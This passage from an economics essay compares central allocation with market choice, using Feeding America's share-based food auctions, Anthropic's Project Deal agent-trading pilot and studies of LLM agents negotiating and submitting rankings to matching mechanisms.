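But people don't value every choice. Most of the workers in Rusak and colleagues' study didn't bother to rank all their tasks, and few people would feel diminished if somebody else picked their detergent. A planner could ask people which decisions they want to make for themselves. If Ana says she wants to choose her shifts but doesn't care who picks the canteen menu, a planner that takes her preferences seriously has to let her choose her shifts, even if it already knows which ones she will choose.

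A market doesn't necessarily give people more choice than a planner would. Someone with no savings, in a town with one employer, has little choice about her hours, and might have more if a planner gave her a budget of pretend money to spend on shifts. If an AI agent does all her buying, she can have as few decisions to make in a market as under a plan. A planner could also send Ana her predicted roster as a proposal she can change. That would preserve some of the value of choosing, but only if she considers the alternatives, and participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment often accepted an assistant's plans without noticing their faults.

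## What happened when recipients, or AI agents acting for them, made the choices?

Feeding America, a US charity that passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks, used to decide centrally who got what. In 2005 it let the food banks bid for the food instead. Prendergast (2017), who was on the committee that designed the new system, describes the change in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*.

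### The queue

Under the old system, the charity offered each truckload to whichever food bank had received the least food relative to its need, which the charity measured mainly by the number of poor people in the area. The food bank had four to six hours to accept and had to pay for transport. If it refused, the charity usually moved it down the queue as if it had accepted, and offered the truckload to the next food bank.

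Under the queue, a food bank with 1% more need received about 1% more pounds of food, as the charity had intended. But the charity treated a pound of potatoes like a pound of pasta. It also knew little about the roughly three quarters of the food banks' food that came from elsewhere, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

Even when the charity knew a food bank was unlikely to want a load, such as tinned fruit on the other side of the country, it usually followed the queue to avoid any appearance of favouritism, according to a draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016).

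Under the queue, accepting a load also often didn't mean that a food bank needed it. Altmann estimates in *Choice by Design* that food banks were about three times as willing to accept a given load under the queue as under the later system, because they didn't know when they would next be offered something they needed.

### Bidding with shares

The committee created an artificial currency called shares, which food banks can spend only on food. Each food bank gets shares in proportion to its need, so a food bank in a rich city can't outbid the others by raising more money. Every night at midnight, the charity redistributes the shares spent that day in the same proportions. If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one with 2% of the total need gets 200.

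Auctions take place twice a day, with about 50 truckloads on offer daily. Bids are secret and the highest bidder pays what it bid, so food banks have a reason to bid less than a load is worth to them. Prendergast argued for charging the winner the second-highest bid, which would have reduced that incentive, but other committee members thought a clear rule was more important.

Many of the other rules protect small food banks, which can borrow shares or split a truckload with others. Food banks can also sell food they got elsewhere, and can bid below zero, which means they receive shares for taking food nobody wants. One director on the committee said at first that he was a socialist and didn't believe in markets, but he later became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

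### What the prices showed

Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of fresh produce cost about 8% as much as a pound of the median type of food, while cereal, nappies and pasta cost over three times as much as the median. A food bank could get 49 pounds of produce for the price of one pound of cereal. Produce was cheap because most food banks already had so much of it that another pound was worth almost nothing to them, not because they disliked it.

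Food banks also differed in what they bought. Prendergast divides them into those that bought more of the expensive foods than average and those that bought less. If both groups had spent all their shares, a typical food bank in the first group would have received over 700,000 fewer pounds of cheap food a year than under an equal division, and about 100,000 more pounds of expensive food. A typical one in the second group would have received about 400,000 more pounds of cheap food and 60,000 fewer pounds of expensive food. In fact, the first group left many of its shares unspent, which lowered prices, so the second group got more of both kinds.

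The published version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that moving food to different places raised its value by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks also saved $16 million a year by choosing food closer to them. Donations rose by over 100 million pounds, but we can't be sure how much of this the new system caused, because there was no similar charity to compare it with.

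Altmann used bids from 2014 to 2017, including losing ones, to simulate both systems. The estimated gain is larger, equivalent to 32.7% more food, and about 88% of food banks are better off. Altmann also simulated systems in between, to find out where the gain came from:

| Change | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| Offering each load to every food bank, instead of the ten or so there was time to ask | 16% |
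| Letting food banks show how much they want a load by bidding | 36% |
| Auctioning loads in batches, so that food banks can see what else is available | 48% |

The margins of error are wide, so bidding may have mattered more than batches. Both economists also use the food banks' bids to measure value. A director bids for what the food bank can store and what its clients seem to need, but the clients don't bid.

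### Could a questionnaire have shown the same?

A questionnaire could have shown some of this. If the charity had asked directors in 2004 what they were short of, many would probably have said cereal, and Idaho's director would have said that Idaho had enough potatoes. These facts were scattered among 210 organisations, which is the problem Hayek described, but they weren't tacit.

But the answers would soon have been out of date. The gap between the two groups' purchases is much larger when Prendergast compares food banks over two months instead of five years, because many food banks switch between cheap and expensive food depending on what else has arrived. Altmann attributes 93% of the otherwise unexplained variation in bids to changes in the food banks' stocks, nearly all of which a yearly survey would miss.

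Directors would also have had little reason to limit their requests on a form, since every food bank could ask for cereal without giving anything up. With shares, a director who wants cereal has to give up a great deal of produce. Even an honest director might have struggled to say how many pounds of produce a pound of cereal was worth, because nobody had ever had to make that trade.

The charity could have solved these problems with a daily form on which each food bank divided a limited number of points among that day's loads, but that would be very similar to bidding. A simpler daily form, on which food banks only ranked the loads, might still have achieved much of the gain, because much of the gain came from seeing all the loads at once. Altmann couldn't test this because computing how food banks would behave was too hard.

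The committee worried that some directors would find online auctions intimidating, so it let food banks describe their needs to a member of the charity's staff, who would bid for them. According to Prendergast, no food bank used this option except for short periods when a director was on holiday. This shows that directors preferred to bid for themselves, but not that the staff member would have bid badly.

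### Claude trades employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade on behalf of 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat system, and could not consult the people they represented.

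The researchers ran the market four times, but participants exchanged their belongings according to only one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny how accurately Claude had judged his taste, but Claude also needed information about what he had at home, just as the charity needed information about Idaho's potatoes. This was a failure of elicitation, and better bargaining would only have lowered the price of the second snowboard. Asking him one question before the purchase would have prevented the duplicate, but the researchers had ruled out such questions.

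An agent that knows little about a person may also choose what most people like. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that people's choices became less distinctive and less varied when AI agents made them. Most of the personalised agents did little to preserve the difference between people with unusual tastes and those with ordinary ones.

### The same instructions, but different prices

In two of the four runs, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The researchers didn't tell participants about this until the end.

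For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. In the real run, people averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each, so at that rate someone with Haiku would end up about $14 worse off than someone with Opus. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

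Each person gave only one interview, and its answers shaped the agent's instructions in every run, so the interviews don't explain these differences. Haiku may have bargained badly or used the same instructions less well. For example, Opus first asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several agents showed interest, while Haiku asked $40 and got $35.

People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was about 4 whichever model had made the deal. But the average could also be about 4 if some deals were unfair to one side and some to the other. Participants also ranked the four sets of deals their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a difference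 that could be due to chance.

With only 28 people, the study could easily have missed a real preference for Opus. Someone might also reasonably prefer the Haiku results because they included a book she wanted, even if she paid $2 too much for it. The ranking covered both what the agents bought and how much they paid, so it's a poor test of whether people can spot a bad price. Still, nothing in the study suggests that people would have complained or changed agents.

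Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once the researchers accounted for that, the remaining difference could be due to chance. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining didn't pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request.

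However, people chose their own bargaining style, so the aggressive sellers may have differed from the rest in other ways. Naming a high price is also a way of bargaining hard, and the analysis removes its effect. The comparison between models is more reliable because the researchers assigned the models at random.

Anthropic was testing its own models, and the participants were all employees who had volunteered, were trading with colleagues and had been given money to spend. Anthropic calls the project a pilot and notes that the market wasn't especially competitive. Agents working for companies with something to gain might try to trick each other, which would probably make the difference between strong and weak agents more important.

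### The person who writes the instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) found almost the opposite. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for an AI agent buying a used Toyota and another for an agent selling it, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy a similar car for $22,000, so any price in between was better for both than no deal. Participants earned larger bonuses when their agents did better.

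The researchers had given everyone the same goal. Even so, a statistical summary of the wording of people's instructions explained about 63% of the variation in results, and the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%. Better models made little difference. If only the model mattered, results would have varied only because language models give somewhat different answers each time.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an AI agent well "machine fluency". Results varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people negotiated for themselves, and the effects of gender and personality were sometimes reversed. People who bargain well in person may therefore get poor results from an agent.

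*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote the instructions for their AI agents. According to a summary of its more than 180,000 negotiations in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value.

The difference most likely comes from who wrote the instructions. In Project Deal, Claude asked everyone similar questions and the researchers built the agents' instructions from the answers, so how well people wrote mattered less. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, prompts written by Claude also conveyed people's preferences slightly better than the prompts people wrote themselves. Project Deal also compared only aggressive instructions with all the others, while Imas and colleagues compared everything people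 wrote. Nobody has yet tested both ways of instructing agents in the same market.

If that explanation is right, an interview could reduce the disadvantage of writing poor instructions, but not that of having a weaker model. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes another study that found large differences in skill between AI agents.

### Agents in a matching market

Instead of negotiating with each other, agents can submit rankings to a central mechanism that decides who gets what. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared the two approaches in markets with five agents on each side, such as job seekers and companies.

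One of the mechanisms was deferred acceptance. Each job seeker applies to her favourite company. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. If a company gets a better applicant later, it drops the one it was keeping. This continues until no rejected job seeker has anywhere left to apply. The result is stable, meaning no job seeker and company would both rather have each other than the matches they got. Because no acceptance is final until the end, a job seeker loses nothing by applying to her favourite first, so she has no reason to misreport her ranking.

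The mechanisms generally produced more stable and efficient results than free negotiation. The agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people do. In an earlier experiment with people, only 45% to 55% told the truth under deferred acceptance.

But the agents' honesty doesn't seem to have come from understanding the incentives. They were also more truthful than people under a variant of deferred acceptance that cancels applications which push someone else out of a job but don't win it in the end. This variant is better for job seekers as a group, but a job seeker can sometimes gain by lying. And agents weren't always more truthful under top trading cycles than under this variant, even though job seekers can't gain by lying under top trading cycles, where they in effect trade their priority at different companies. An agent that tells the truth whatever the rules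 makes the allocator's work easier, but the person it represents may sometimes miss out on a better job.

The experiment doesn't test elicitation, because Hoshino and colleagues gave the agents their rankings. In practice, an agent would first have to learn the recipient's ranking, as the LLM proxies for course allocation tried to do. If it got the ranking wrong, it would honestly report the wrong preferences, and a strategy-proof mechanism wouldn't correct the mistake.

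### If preferences become cheap to convey

Shahidi and colleagues say elicitation can fail because people can't fully state what they want or because the agent misunderstands what they said. The first failure is more likely when many things matter. Somebody selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light and dozens of other things. Similarly, an agent can sell a snowboard if it knows the lowest acceptable price, but needs to know much more to buy one. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect the complexity of people's preferences to be a key predictor of where they use AI agents. But they also expect AI agents to catch on first where people already hire human agents, as many do to buy a home.

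They also argue that an agent must learn when to act alone and when to ask. Asking about every $12 purchase would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but asking about the few expensive or unusual ones would take little time. To recognize an unusual purchase, the agent must already know something about the person. An agent that didn't know about the first snowboard would have had no particular reason other than price to ask about the second.

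If agents do learn preferences with little effort, markets could use mechanisms that are now impractical. Job and dating sites rarely use deferred acceptance, partly because nobody will rank thousands of employers or strangers. They recommend options instead, often the same popular ones to everybody, which leaves many people without a match. An agent could turn a short description of what someone wants into a full ranking. It could also ask an employer about maternity leave without revealing which applicant wanted to know.

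This is mostly a forecast. Hoshino and colleagues' results support the part about mechanisms, since agents used deferred acceptance well once they had a ranking. The part about turning descriptions into rankings is less certain, and the interviews in Project Deal weren't meant to produce anything as detailed as a ranking.

Shahidi and colleagues also warn that easier communication can make markets work worse. Employers used to be able to infer from an application that somebody wanted the job enough to spend an evening on it. If an agent can send a thousand tailored applications overnight, employers have more to read and learn less from each one. Platforms may respond by charging for applications or limiting their number. A charge would favour richer applicants, but a platform could avoid that by giving everyone the same budget of artificial currency, much as Feeding America gives food banks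 artificial currency according to need.
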